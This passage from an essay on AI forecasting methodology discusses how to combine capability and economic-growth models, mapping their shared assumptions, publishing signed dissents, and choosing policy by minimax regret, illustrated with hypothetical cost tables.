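Recruiting models with opposed assumptions would do more to reduce ρ. Sarma and colleagues describe three groups of experts. One expects that more compute and modest improvements to current methods will be enough for human-level AI. Another thinks current methods lack something essential, such as an internal model of how the world works. The third expects slow economic change however capable AI becomes.

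The first and third groups have models that could take part, but the second has almost none. Nearly all the capability models assume that enough effective compute will produce the required abilities, though Cotra left some probability that it wouldn't. Because these models share that assumption, their agreement can't be evidence for it.

The convener could pay someone to build the missing model, but a model made to order might be weak. It would be cheaper to ask the existing teams for a run in which progress stalls. Kwa's note for METR already describes such a case, in which growth in compute and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies find nothing new worth spending resources on.

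Whichever models take part, the analyst should publish a map of what they share. A short version might look like this:

| Assumption or source | Models and forecasts that use it |
|---|---|
| More training compute lets AI do more tasks | Cotra; Davidson; *GATE*; AI Futures Model; Kwa; Korinek and Suh |
| Training requirement estimated from the brain | Cotra; Davidson; *GATE* |
| METR's time horizons | METR's trend; AI Futures Model; Tadepalli |
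| Similar compute path after 2030 | AI Futures Model; Kwa |
| One fixed value for how easily tasks substitute for one another | Jones and Tonetti; *GATE*; Korinek and colleagues |
| AI pays off for 23 percent of the work it could affect | Acemoglu; Penn Wharton; IMF |

Readers could use the map to see which agreements deserve little weight. Teams might object to entries that make their work look derivative, and the map can't include an omission that nobody has noticed.

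Signed dissents would show who disagrees with the main conclusions and why. The AI Futures Project's forecasters already publish separate forecasts under their own names, and readers of the project's blog disagree about whether this helps. One wrote that if Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't convince each other, studying their forecasts wouldn't change the reader's own view much either. Another found it interesting that forecasters with similar information expected such different speeds.

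The second reader has the better argument, as long as dissenting teams explain their reasons. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values. Each dissenting team should therefore name the assumption it disputes and estimate how much that assumption changes the result. One page per team would be enough, since longer statements would make the comparison hard to find.

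### When disagreement looks like ignorance

These safeguards make the range of forecasts wider, which can mislead readers in the opposite direction. The range tends to grow with the number of models even if nobody's knowledge changes. With independent errors of five years, the earliest and latest forecasts are typically about 8 years apart when there are three forecasts, 14 when there are eight and 19 when there are twenty. One badly built model can widen the range much further.

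An official who sees growth forecasts ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points may conclude that nobody knows anything and decide to wait. The convener can prevent some of this by reporting conclusions that hold whichever model family is left out. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that it matters little for planning whether human-level AI arrives in 2027 or 2030, because both dates are far earlier than those common five years ago.

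Discarding the average doesn't solve the problem either. *Uncertain Climate Forecasts From Multimodel Ensembles* (2010) considers what to do when few models are independent and their results are far apart. One option is to keep the spread of the results but assume that the average change is zero. For AI, that assumption isn't neutral, because zero extra growth is close to Acemoglu's forecast.

Manski reports that climate modelers produce single projections partly because they think policymakers need them. With Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio, he proposes keeping several credible models and choosing a policy by minimax regret. Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best policy would have been if a given model is correct. The decision-maker chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A made-up example has two models, one slow and one fast, and a government that could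 prepare for job losses:

| Policy | Total cost if the slow model is right | Total cost if the fast model is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Some preparation | 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Full preparation | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If the fast model is right, the best policy costs 30 and doing nothing costs 70 more, so doing nothing has a regret of 70. Some preparation has the smallest maximum regret. Adding ten more versions of the slow model wouldn't change that choice, because this method doesn't consider how many models predict each outcome.

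However, extreme models have more influence under this method. If the convener admitted a third model in which some preparation costs 250 in total and full preparation costs 30, the largest regret from some preparation would rise to 220, and the government would switch to full preparation. A bug in the third model could therefore determine the policy.

Some users have to use a single forecast. A pension fund's planning software, for example, may accept only one growth rate. For these users, the convener could publish the overall median and the medians recalculated with each model family left out in turn. In the growth example, the fund would see 1.5, 0.15 and 18, and could run its plans on all three.
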